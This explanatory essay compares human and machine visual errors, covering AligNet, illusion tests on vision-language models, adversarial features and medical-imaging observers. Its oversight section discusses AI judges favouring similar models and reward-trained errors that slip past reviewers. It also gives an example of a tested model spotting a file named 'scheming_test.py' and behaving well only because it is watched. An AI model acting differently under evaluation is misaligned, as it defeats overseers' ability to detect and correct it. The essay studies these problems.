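Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced error consistency to find out whether two systems use the same strategy. They argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient to conclude that they do. Quicksort and Mergesort, for instance, sort lists in different ways but always produce the same result, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

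Noise makes a low score weaker evidence of different strategies than this argument suggests. If a person's only errors are random lapses, their errors on a second pass will fall on different images, and they will score about 0 even with themselves. A high score can also mislead, because some errors come from the stimulus and any good observer would make them. In the earlier white-noise example, the person and the ideal observer have 52 errors in common, which gives a κ of 0.37. If the person's shortfall comes entirely from internal noise, their κ with themselves on a second pass is only 0.27. A machine built purely for accuracy can therefore agree with a person more than the person agrees with themselves, without having learned anything from human answers. Photographs have no exact ideal observer, so error consistency on them can't separate these unavoidable errors from specifically human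 faults.

Patterns of confusion can reveal differences that accuracy scores don't show. In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) treated people and 18 networks as channels that pass on limited information about an image. They used the categories each one confused to estimate how much information it needs to keep its errors to a given level. The trade-off between information and error was gradual for people, but for most types of network it was steeper or changed more abruptly. CLIP was about as accurate as people, but its trade-off still differed from theirs.

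Such methods can show that two systems behave differently, but they are less good at identifying how either one works. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) examines the common practice of adjusting a network's internal representation to fit human judgements of which of three images is the odd one out. The adjustment improves predictions of these judgements, but quite different networks can then predict them about equally well. As a result, even a very large set of judgements may not identify the right model.

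None of these measures can determine whether a machine should make human errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* argues that human-like errors make a machine more predictable and its failures more acceptable. Error scores alone can't test that claim because it is about the people who rely on the machine. The same score can also be good or bad depending on what the machine is for. Suppose a radiologist and a machine are each right on 80 films out of 100. If κ is 0.5, the machine is a fairly good stand-in for the radiologist in an experiment, but when it is used as a second reader, both get the same 12 films wrong. If κ is 0, it is a poor stand-in, but both get only 4 films wrong.

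## What is gained and lost by training machines to agree with people

Developers can make a machine agree with people more by training it on human judgements. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and several other institutions did this with a method called AligNet, and the networks also became more accurate. AligNet used judgements that have no right or wrong answer, so although the result seems to support training machines to match people, it provides little evidence about copying human mistakes.

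### How AligNet works

In the task behind AligNet, a person picks the odd one out from pictures of three objects. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) started from 4.7 million such choices by 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects. Given a lizard, a bird and a leaf, most people would presumably pick the leaf, because the other two are animals. A standard image classifier might pick the bird, because the lizard and the leaf have similar colours and textures.

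The researchers first built a teacher that predicts human choices. They took SigLIP, a network that had learned from images with captions. Like other networks, it turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity S of two images is the dot product of their lists. The researchers fitted a linear transformation of these lists so that the similarities would match human choices. The teacher's probability that images i and j belong together, which makes k the odd one out, is

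P(k is the odd one out) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

If the lizard and the bird have a similarity of 2, the lizard and the leaf 1, and the bird and the leaf 0, the teacher picks the leaf as the odd one out with 67% probability. The researchers fitted the transformation to an estimate of how people's choices are split among the three options, so the teacher also learned to spread its probabilities more evenly where people disagree. Its agreement with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Random guessing would give 33%, and the noise ceiling is 66.7%.

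The teacher then produced far more data than people could. The researchers used it to sort the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They made 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. They then fine-tuned several other networks, the students, to reproduce those probabilities. A penalty kept each student's weights close to their starting values to preserve what it had already learned.

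To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. When the three objects came from very different categories, the students matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time before fine-tuning and 66% to 69% afterwards. A typical person matched the majority of the others only 62% of the time, so the fine-tuned students predicted the usual choice better than a typical person does. Fine-tuning also raised the correlation between a student's uncertainty and the time people took to choose, from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

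The students also did better on tests with correct answers. When they learned new categories from a single labelled picture of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also improved when the test pictures showed different varieties of a category from the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

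Copying human errors is not needed to explain these gains. A network that already groups lizards with other animals can more easily learn "animal" from one picture of a lizard. Some of the gain may also come from SigLIP, which had learned from captioned images that some of the students had never seen. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that perfect alignment with people may not always be desirable, because human judgement has flaws, and they leave open how to learn from human knowledge without imitating those flaws.

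### The U-shaped result

Earlier work had suggested that a little more agreement with people can make a network worse. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar two images are, then tested how well each model learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples. The most human-like models did best, but the least human-like ones did better than those in the middle. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-A. By one measure of alignment, the five most human-like models were right on 60% of its images, the five least human-like on 31%, and five of average alignment on 10%.

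Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted a U-shape from information theory. In their model, a teacher describes a new object to a student only through comparisons, such as "it is more like a dog than a boat". If the two organise objects differently, some share ε of these answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. Each answer then carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. With no disagreement, this is 1 bit. At an ε of 0.1 it is 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons, and at 0.4 it needs about 34 times as many. At 0.5 the answers carry no information. Above 0.5 they become informative again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can turn them back.

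This argument explains the success of human-like models better than the success of the least human-like models. A network that groups images by criteria unrelated to those people use should disagree with people about half the time, which is where the formula predicts the worst performance. To benefit from low alignment, it would have to systematically reverse human similarity judgments, which seems unlikely. The good performance at the low end of the U may be due more to the designs of particular models. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that all the models in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples.

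They also conclude more broadly that alignment with people is often sufficient for these abilities but not necessary, and this conclusion does not depend on that part of the theory. They limit it to tasks that people do well. They argue that a model for protein folding should match the physical laws that govern proteins, not how people think about proteins.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) later found a weaker link with a different kind of robustness. It tested 118 models on images with tiny changes chosen to make the models fail. A model's average similarity to human behaviour explained only about 7% of the variation in resistance to the weakest attacks, and had no significant relationship with resistance to stronger ones. Some individual tests predicted resistance much better, especially tests of how a model responds to texture and shape, so it seems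 to matter which human trait a model shares. Both studies compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides their resemblance to people. AligNet is stronger evidence about the effect of training models to agree with people, because it compared the same networks before and after that training.

### Accuracy and resemblance to the brain

Human-like grouping may make a network more accurate, but Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that more accurate networks are no longer more human-like, though they once were. Their first piece of evidence comes from recordings of the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects. Researchers show the same images to monkeys and to a network, then use the network's internal activity to predict the neurons' activity.

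For years, networks that classified images better also predicted the neurons' activity better. When networks reached roughly 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the best predictions explained about half of the variation in the recordings. As networks became more accurate than that, the best predictions got worse, and a second set of recordings showed the same reversal. EVA-02, the classifier that repeats many of ImageNet's labelling mistakes, was more accurate than people on a corrected version of the test but predicted the neurons' activity no better than a network from 2019.

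Linsley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and compared these with the pixels that most affect a network's decision. The network that matched people best captured about half of the variation in what they highlighted. More accurate networks matched people less well, partly because they also used backgrounds and watermarks.

Other results suggest that networks can become more accurate without losing resemblance. Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts that people had highlighted, which made them better at predicting the neurons. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 networks and looked for ways of grouping images that many networks share. Networks with more of these shared groupings predicted monkey neurons and human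 similarity judgements better, but a network's accuracy did not explain how many it had. The decline may therefore come from how developers have pursued accuracy rather than from a conflict between accuracy and resemblance.

The measurements are also somewhat uncertain. Klein and colleagues showed that Brain-Score, the source of the first set of results, cannot reliably rank its top models, so the long-term trend is more trustworthy than a comparison of two networks. A network that models the brain poorly can still be a good tool. Linsley and colleagues say that these networks' unfamiliar strategies may be highly valuable for analysing medical images.

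### Why different errors are useful

One reason to want unfamiliar strategies is that they may fail on different cases. Suppose two readers each err on 10% of films. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of films. If their error consistency is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. When two readers have the same error rate e and an error consistency of κ,

share of cases where both are wrong = e² + κe(1 − e)

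If a perfect referee settled every disagreement, the only errors left would be on films that both readers got wrong. But the referee would have more work with the independent readers, who disagree on 18% of films, than with the similar readers, who disagree on 9%.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that a less accurate person can help a machine more than a more accurate machine can. They used small photographs that crowd workers had labelled with about 82% accuracy, and trained 13 classifiers on such labels. One classifier was right on 85.0% of test images. When it was paired with a human labeller, at least one of them was right on 95.8% of images, compared with 92.3% when it was paired with another machine that had 90.0% accuracy. Error consistency, calculated from these figures, is about 0.1 between the classifier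 and the person, and about 0.56 between the two machines.

In practice, no one knows in advance whether the machine or its partner is right, so Liu and colleagues also tested a simple rule that used the partner's answer whenever the machine's confidence was low. The rule raised the most accurate classifier's accuracy from 90.0% to 92.7% when its partner was a person, and to 91.1% when its partner was another machine.

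Random lapses by the workers probably account for some of the low error consistency, so the low consistency shows less about how people and machines see. The classifiers were also far less accurate than the best current ones, which make fewer errors for people to correct.

This second limit is easy to quantify. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses "opportunity" for the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and "risk" for the reverse. If an AI is right 98% of the time and a person 80%, the opportunity is at most 2% of cases and the risk is at least 18%. Sending cases to the person then helps only if the developer can pick out the few that the AI gets wrong.

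In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) cite an analysis of 106 studies in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They attribute this to correlated errors, and derive a correlation threshold above which no rule for combining two answers and their confidence ratings can beat the better member. When they combined people's and machines' answers to image-classification questions, teams below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while teams above it gained 0.3%, which could be chance.

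The threshold itself is less convincing than this pattern. The formula is exact only for accuracies near 50%. For two readers who are each 80% accurate, it gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. For two equally good readers, signal detection theory predicts a gradual decline and no cut-off. If r is the correlation between the noise in their decision variables, averaging the two variables gives

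d′ of the team = d′ × √(2/(1 + r))

Two readers with a d′ of 2 are each right 84% of the time if tumours are present on half the films. Together they are right 92% of the time when r is 0, 88% when r is 0.5 and 85% when r is 0.9. The gain disappears only when r is 1, although in practice people's confidence ratings may be too crude for them to obtain a small gain.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether instructions can make a model's errors differ from people's in forecasting, where the two tend to go in the same direction. The researchers told models, for example, to argue against the human view or to correct for likely human mistakes. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task turned the correlation between human and model errors from positive to negative.

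Human and AI errors can also become more alike after deployment, when people see the AI's answer before they give their own. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of cases, and a person working alone is right on 80%, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. After seeing the AI's answers, the person might be right on 85% of the cases that the AI gets right and 35% of those it gets wrong. The person's overall accuracy is still 80%, so a hospital that tracked only that figure would not notice that the share of all cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong had fallen from 8% to 3.5%.

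People can do even worse if they treat the AI's advice as independent evidence. The advice usually rests partly on information they already have, so they count that information twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a weak AI can make such a person less accurate than they would be alone. The more the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the team does best.

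### When an AI shares its overseer's mistakes

Shared errors weaken supervision because an overseer who makes the same mistake as the AI won't notice it. Suppose the AI and the overseer each err on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and the overseer objects whenever their answers differ. The overseer catches 90% of the AI's mistakes if their errors are independent, but only 45% if their error consistency is 0.5.

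Training the AI on the overseer's approval can make this worse, because it rewards any mistake the overseer takes for a correct answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) applies this argument to a plan to have AI systems do AI safety research. It argues that training for human approval leaves mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Other sciences often correct such errors through later experiments, but here a false assurance of safety could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before the error is found. The paper gives reasons to expect this problem but does not measure its size.

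Developers increasingly use one AI to check another, but AI models' errors overlap too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity between language models with a version of error consistency that accounts for the models' probabilities and which wrong answers they give. They had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. All nine favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the smaller Qwen model was right less often on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% versus 51%).

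Goel and colleagues also repeated the weak-to-strong set-up with 12 pairs of models and found that the strong model gained more from the weak supervisor's labels when the two models differed more. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued in newer models, AI overseers may share more of their errors just as people come to rely on them more. The study shows only correlations, however, and uses multiple-choice questions to measure similarity.

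Choosing an overseer from a different company helps only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing model families lowers the correlation between errors but does not remove the blind spot. The study also tested probes, simple classifiers that use an overseer's internal activity instead of its written verdict. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. They did better because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

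*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that AI often outperforms human overseers, but argues that possible shared blind spots are a reason to keep people involved. People help most when they know something the AI does not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment on supervising AI that had more encouraging results, and concluded that such knowledge had probably contributed to them. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

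### The case for familiar errors

Human-like errors may still be easier to manage, because people can guess where they will occur. Bowkis and colleagues make this point too, warning that AI systems may make "alien mistakes" that reviewers do not think to look for. In their example, an AI writes a test for whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The tested model could see the name and behave well for that reason. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

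Some experimental evidence suggests that people work better with machines that organise the world as they do. In the 2024 study *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching*, 480 people learned to sort objects into categories from a machine teacher. A teacher that made no errors but had a representational alignment of 0.3 with its students was about as effective as one that was wrong 40% of the time but had an alignment of 0.8. However, the benefit came from shared ideas of similarity rather than shared errors, and the experiment did not ask people to predict when the teacher would be wrong.

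AligNet offers another indirect hint that training networks to agree with people might help users know when to doubt them. Its networks became less certain on the triplets that people took longer to judge. But those triplets have no correct answer, so this result does not show that users could predict real mistakes.

Predicting where errors will occur is also different from detecting a particular error. If radiologists know that people often miss nodules behind the heart, and that a machine has the same weakness, they can order a CT scan for high-risk patients even when the machine reports nothing and they see no nodule on the film themselves. This precaution depends on knowing about the weakness, and radiologists may not know about an error that everyone makes, because the machine's wrong answer will look right to them too.

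## Questions about appearance and questions about fact

Optical illusions are errors that nearly everyone shares. In one illusion, two red circles are the same size, but small black circles surround the left one and large black circles surround the right one. The left circle looks larger to most people, even after they have measured both. Neither is larger in physical size, so a machine that copies the usual human answer to "Which circle is larger?" gets it wrong.

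Suppose someone looking at the picture asks a program to delete "the larger red circle". They mean the left one, and a program that replies that the circles are equal has misunderstood the request. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues use this phrase in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) to argue that machines need to understand how illusions look to people. A machine could pick the intended circle because it is subject to the illusion itself. It could also measure the circles correctly and predict how they look to people, which would let it answer questions about both fact and appearance.

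An AI system should match people's answers when a question is about how something looks, and be accurate when it is about how the thing actually is. People often use the same words for both questions, and with a photograph those words can also refer to the image itself. Shinozaki and colleagues discuss a picture of several cars that each cover the same area of the image, although the farthest one looks largest. "Which car is the largest?" could refer to area in the image, in which case the cars are equal, or to the real cars, in which case the farthest is largest, because a distant object must be bigger to cover the same area. A person who answers by appearance is therefore right about the real cars but wrong about the image.

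### Watanabe's test of 25 illusions

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested whether two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, distinguish the two kinds of question. He drew new pictures of 25 classical illusions, so the models could not have seen the same images in training. He also drew a reversed version and a control version of each illusion. The reversed version of the circles swaps the small and large surrounding circles, which makes the other red circle look larger. The control has no misleading surroundings. He made four drawings of each version, for a total of 300 images.

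Watanabe asked about every image in eight ways. One question was about physical fact, such as which of two lines is actually longer. The other seven were about how the picture looks. Of these, one was neutral and one included a warning not to be fooled by appearances. Three included the information that the picture was an illusion, what kind of illusion it was, or its name. The last two began with an answer, which was true in one and false in the other. Each question had three wordings, and the models answered each wording 16 times per image, with step-by-step thinking switched off and on, for a total of 460,800 answers.

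| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers when asked how it looks, after being told the truth | Illusions (of 25) with an effect due to the picture, after being told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 6 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 14 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 16 |

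The models clearly responded to the difference between "is" and "looks". On questions about appearance, telling them the name of the illusion or the true answer did not make illusion answers less common, but the warning did, especially with thinking on.

However, the percentages for appearance overstate the illusions' effect. A model told that two lines are equal and then asked "Even so, which line looks longer?" may simply pick one. Watanabe therefore looked only at answers that named a side and calculated what share named the side the illusion favours. A model that always says "top" scores 50% on this measure, because the reversed pictures favour the bottom. After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking scored 85% (95% confidence interval 74–96%). Haiku without thinking scored 55%, which is close to guessing.

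The models apparently also gave illusion answers because they recognised a figure and gave the answer that goes with it. The Kanizsa figure has discs with wedges cut out of them, and people see a triangle in the space between the wedges. In the control image, the wedges face outwards and people see no triangle, but the models still reported one in 90–100% of their answers. They also gave the illusion answer to at least 94% of questions about the controls for the Fraser spiral, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern. In a check before the main experiment, the illusion's name and typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before they replied.

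A model's answer about an illusion can depend on both recognizing the illusion and the picture itself. The models described the "rotating snakes" pattern as appearing to turn even after Watanabe had rearranged its light and dark parts so that people see no motion. But when asked a neutral question about the real illusion, Sonnet with thinking gave the direction people would be expected to see in 99% of its answers. Haiku gave the same direction whichever way the pattern ran.

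Watanabe also falsely told the models that the side the illusion makes look smaller was slightly larger, and then asked which side looked larger. Of the answers that named a side, 81–87% still named the one the illusion makes look larger. On control images, Sonnet named the side in the false statement 84% of the time, so the illusion seems to have outweighed a statement that Sonnet would otherwise have followed. We can't infer the same for Haiku without thinking, because it tended to contradict the statement on control images too.

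Watanabe collected no human data and took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research, so some of his drawings may affect people differently. Both models come from one developer and could answer only in one word. He adds that the models may have learned how people describe such figures. The reversed pictures rule out the possibility that the models memorised which side to choose, but the models may still have memorised a rule, such as "a circle among small circles looks larger". A program that has to delete the correct circle would work under either explanation.

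The results on physical facts have a different weakness, which is that a model could pass the test by recognising an illusion and answering "same". The two things to compare were always equal in the illusion pictures, and real differences of 10% appeared only in some of the controls. Accuracy at identifying the larger side in those controls was at least 99% in three of the four settings, but this doesn't rule out the shortcut on the illusion pictures.

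### Recognising an illusion without looking closely

Shinozaki and colleagues tested for this with fake illusions, in which one red circle really is larger and the surrounding circles make it look larger still. They asked about actual and apparent size separately. On 28 genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the images and Claude 3.5 for 61%. Among 52 people, the most common answers to both questions were correct for 62.5% of the images, because people often got the actual property wrong, especially in colour illusions.

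The researchers then took the genuine illusions that each model had fully understood and showed it the matching fakes. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 14% of the images and Claude 3.5 for none. The models were usually right about appearance but wrong about the actual property. The most common human answers were right on every fake. Claude 3.5 did nearly as badly without the misleading surroundings, so it may not have been able to see many of the differences. GPT-4o improved to 52% without them, which suggests that recall is a likelier explanation for its errors.

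In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in several later models, all of which now have successors. They tested 15 models from four families on classic illusions and on altered versions with a different correct answer. GPT-5 was right on 92% of the originals and 4% of the altered versions. When the misleading surroundings were removed, the same alterations lowered its accuracy less, from 97% to 52%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not show this drop, scoring 46% on the original illusions and 51% on the altered versions.

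Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully did not solve the problem. On size illusions, the instruction raised the model's accuracy on the altered versions by 64 percentage points but lowered it on the originals by 84. That looks more like switching from one stock answer to another than comparing carefully.

A model can therefore do well on tests built from famous illusions by remembering them. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) reports that a model with its vision disabled still answered 88% of the questions about motion illusions correctly. But memory of famous figures can't explain every result. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports that models share people's tendency to misjudge where a line would continue. Its recognition test found strong evidence that the figure was unfamiliar to current models, although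 Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 correctly named three classical illusions every time.

Networks without any language can also respond to illusory shapes. Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2026), in *Seeing What Is Not There*, trained networks to outline simple geometric shapes and then tested them on figures like Kanizsa's. A network that had learned to outline only the visible parts of objects found 16% of the illusory shapes, while one that had also learned to complete partly hidden objects found 28%. None of the networks found an illusory shape in any of the 123 control images. Susceptibility to this illusion may therefore be a side effect of learning to complete partly hidden objects, which is a useful skill.

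*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests that machines might benefit from some illusions, as people do. One example is the Mach band, an exaggerated contrast at the edge between a lighter and a darker area, which helps radiologists see the border between similar tissues. But a program can read the brightness values directly, and exaggerating a difference adds no information. Another example is road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they slow down. A self-driving car should rely on its measured speed, but it should also expect human drivers to brake at those markings.

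### Patterns that predict labels but are invisible to people

Object names raise a similar question, because a classifier can use features of a photograph that nobody sees. Researchers discovered this partly through adversarial images. To make one, a program slightly adjusts the pixels of a photograph of a bear, for example, until a classifier labels it a truck. A person still sees a bear and may not notice any change.

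Such errors look like malfunctions, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them come from patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature f as a number calculated from an image x. Let the label y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. With f scaled to average zero, the feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0

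and robust if it stays useful under the worst small change δ that an attacker can make:

average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers picked a random new class for each training image, changed the image slightly so that a classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A photo of a dog might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog. They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on untouched photographs with their true labels. The new classifier was right 63% of the time, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

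Some visible information may have leaked into the relabelled images, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up that found a small effect of this kind. A stricter version of the experiment avoids this by giving all images of one class the same wrong label, for example labelling every dog as a cat. A classifier that relied on visible dog features would then mislabel dogs in the test images, but the trained classifier still labelled 44% of the test images correctly.

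On one reading of these results, the machine uses real information that people miss. The ideal observer supports this reading, because an invisible change can fool it even though it makes perfect use of the original images. Suppose a tumour changes each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02 noise units, making some brighter and others darker. The length of this pattern is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2 noise units, so the ideal observer has a d′ of 2 and is right 84% of the time when half the films show a tumour. If someone then tampers with the films of patients who have tumours to undo these tiny changes, the ideal observer will miss 84% of the tumours.

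*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) offers a philosophical version of this view. It borrows Daniel Dennett's idea that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every pixel, and it describes training as a search for such patterns. But a mark left by one hospital's scanner is also a real pattern. If sicker patients go to that scanner, the mark may predict disease at that hospital and be useless elsewhere.

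On the other reading, the machine's classifications don't fit the meaning of the category. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns in their own categories if they could recognise them. They surely would for tumours, since doctors already use blood tests to detect things they cannot see. For dogs, the pattern would be more like a paw print, which is good evidence of a dog but not part of what makes something a dog. A classifier that relies on such evidence when the whole animal is in plain view is making a mistake. An accuracy target already counts this as an error, because the picture is of a dog, whatever people say about it.

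*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both readings. The paper repeats the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Classifiers trained only on the invisible patterns reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, compared with 50%. These figures are averaged over the classes so that a common class does not dominate them.

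The researchers also trained classifiers to resist small changes, which makes them rely mainly on robust patterns. On the tissue slides, this lowered accuracy from 89% to 76%. But when blur, noise and other distortions altered the slides, the ordinary classifier fell to 25% and the resistant one only to 46%. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the conditions of use. Their images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the distortions were artificial, so the size of this trade-off in a real clinic is unknown.

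When a model diagnoses disease, a pattern can be legitimate evidence even if no human can see it, but someone needs to check that it stays accurate in new conditions, such as with another scanner. Some adversarial images don't depend on a predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes these as bugs, or blind spots of one particular network, so they give a developer no pattern worth keeping.

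### Are people sensitive to the same patterns?

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, people might respond to them a little, and experiments suggest that they do. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, with one adjusted to make classifiers see a cat and the other to make them see a truck. With no time limit, people chose which version looked more like a cat in some blocks and which looked more like a truck in others.

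When no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of about 256, people chose the classifiers' favoured version 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The difference was statistically reliable with 389 participants, and it grew with larger changes. A network that was not used to make the images chose the same version 85.3% of the time. People and networks therefore share some sensitivity to these changes, but the changes influence people far less. Inattention could explain only a small part of this gap.

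Experiments with more obvious adversarial images have produced conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can guess how machines will label a wide range of them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and machines, which dropped to near chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and possible answers. Even when people guess a machine's label correctly, they may not see the image that way, just as a machine can predict an illusion without being subject to it.

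Newer work uses networks to make images easier for people to classify. *L-WISE* (2024) used a network to adjust images slightly towards their correct category, and people then chose that category more often. The paper asks whether the changes strengthen existing features or add false ones. Higher accuracy cannot settle this, because a false feature that points to the right category also raises accuracy. A false feature could be dangerous in a new medical scan, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

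Training classifiers to resist small changes does not give them human categories either, as Reznik and colleagues found with controversial stimuli.

### When people are the standard

These cases suggest that human answers are the standard when the property depends on human perception. One way to check whether it does is to imagine that everyone's eyes changed overnight. The tumour would still be there and the two circles would still be the same size, but which circle looks larger might change.

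Even when human judgment is the standard, a machine should not copy each person's lapses. It can predict people's usual answer better than a typical person does, as the AligNet networks did.

Colour names seem to fit the rule well. Two paints can reflect different mixtures of light and still look identical, because the eye has only three types of colour receptor. A sensor that can distinguish the paints is more sensitive than a person, but labelling only one of them red would misuse the word. Colour-measuring instruments also depend on human perception, because the standard colour scales from 1931 are based on experiments in which people adjusted mixtures of red, green and blue light until they matched another colour.

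This does not make every human colour judgement correct. Many philosophers hold that something is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, and a whole team of labellers can be wrong about its colour if their screens have a blue tint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people learn colour words from examples such as ripe lemons and tomatoes, and that it is hard to make sense of colours as properties of sensations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes the philosopher Crispin Wright's test of whether a suitable person's judgements determine the facts about a quality. The test only works if there is an independent way to tell who is suitable, which a developer does not have if they keep only the labellers who gave the expected answer.

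The rule also doesn't specify which human response counts. In the Munker-White illusion, stripes of different colours make identical spheres look like different colours. An instrument based on the 1931 experiments measures the spheres as one colour, while people looking at the whole picture see several. Both results are based on human vision. Someone matching paint needs the instrument's measurement, while someone designing a poster needs to know what people will see.

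Offensiveness is harder because there is no agreed normal observer. Suppose a word is a slur against a group that makes up 5% of labellers, and the others do not recognise it as one. A panel of five random labellers will have a majority from that group only about 0.1% of the time, so a majority vote will almost always record the word as harmless. Part of the disagreement is an ordinary factual error, which a developer could fix by explaining the word. If the labellers still disagree, the developer has to decide whose reaction the label should describe. "Offensive" can also mean that people would be right to take offence, and counting reactions does not show whether they would be.

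Image quality can mean how good a picture looks or how well it serves some purpose. Holiday photographs only need to please viewers, but medical scans need to preserve the signs of disease, and Li and colleagues found with CT scans that the usual quality measures can miss whether they do. JPEG compression saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, which is sensible if only people will look at the picture. But it was also one of the distortions Mouton and colleagues tested, although their averages do not show how much of the damage it did. A hospital that judges compressed scans only by eye could approve a setting that removes patterns its software needs.

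## Choosing the target by who uses or relies on the output

As a working rule, medical imaging researchers use an ideal observer to judge a scanner's raw measurements, because software will process these before anyone sees a picture and could in principle use any information they contain. They use people, or a model observer that imitates people, to judge the final picture, because a person will read it.

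*Objective task-based evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical imaging methods* (2021) applies this rule to AI. When an AI method helps to design a scanner or choose its settings, the paper recommends an ideal observer that works directly on the raw measurements, so that the result does not depend on how they are later turned into a picture. When the AI produces the picture, the paper recommends tests with human readers, or with human-like observers if such tests are not feasible. The two kinds of observer are also useful together because, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Hybrid Approach for Approximating the Ideal Observer*, the ideal observer's score shows whether people are already extracting the available information or whether better processing could help them.

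Tests with radiologists are slow and expensive, and a designer may have hundreds of settings to compare. A model observer can read thousands of simulated images and always gives the same answer for the same image.

### How model observers work

An exact ideal observer needs to know how probable every possible image is. The usual substitute is the Hotelling observer, which needs only the average images and the covariances, meaning how much each pixel varies and how far the pixels vary together. Zhou (2026), in *Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method*, gives its template as

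w = K⁻¹Δg

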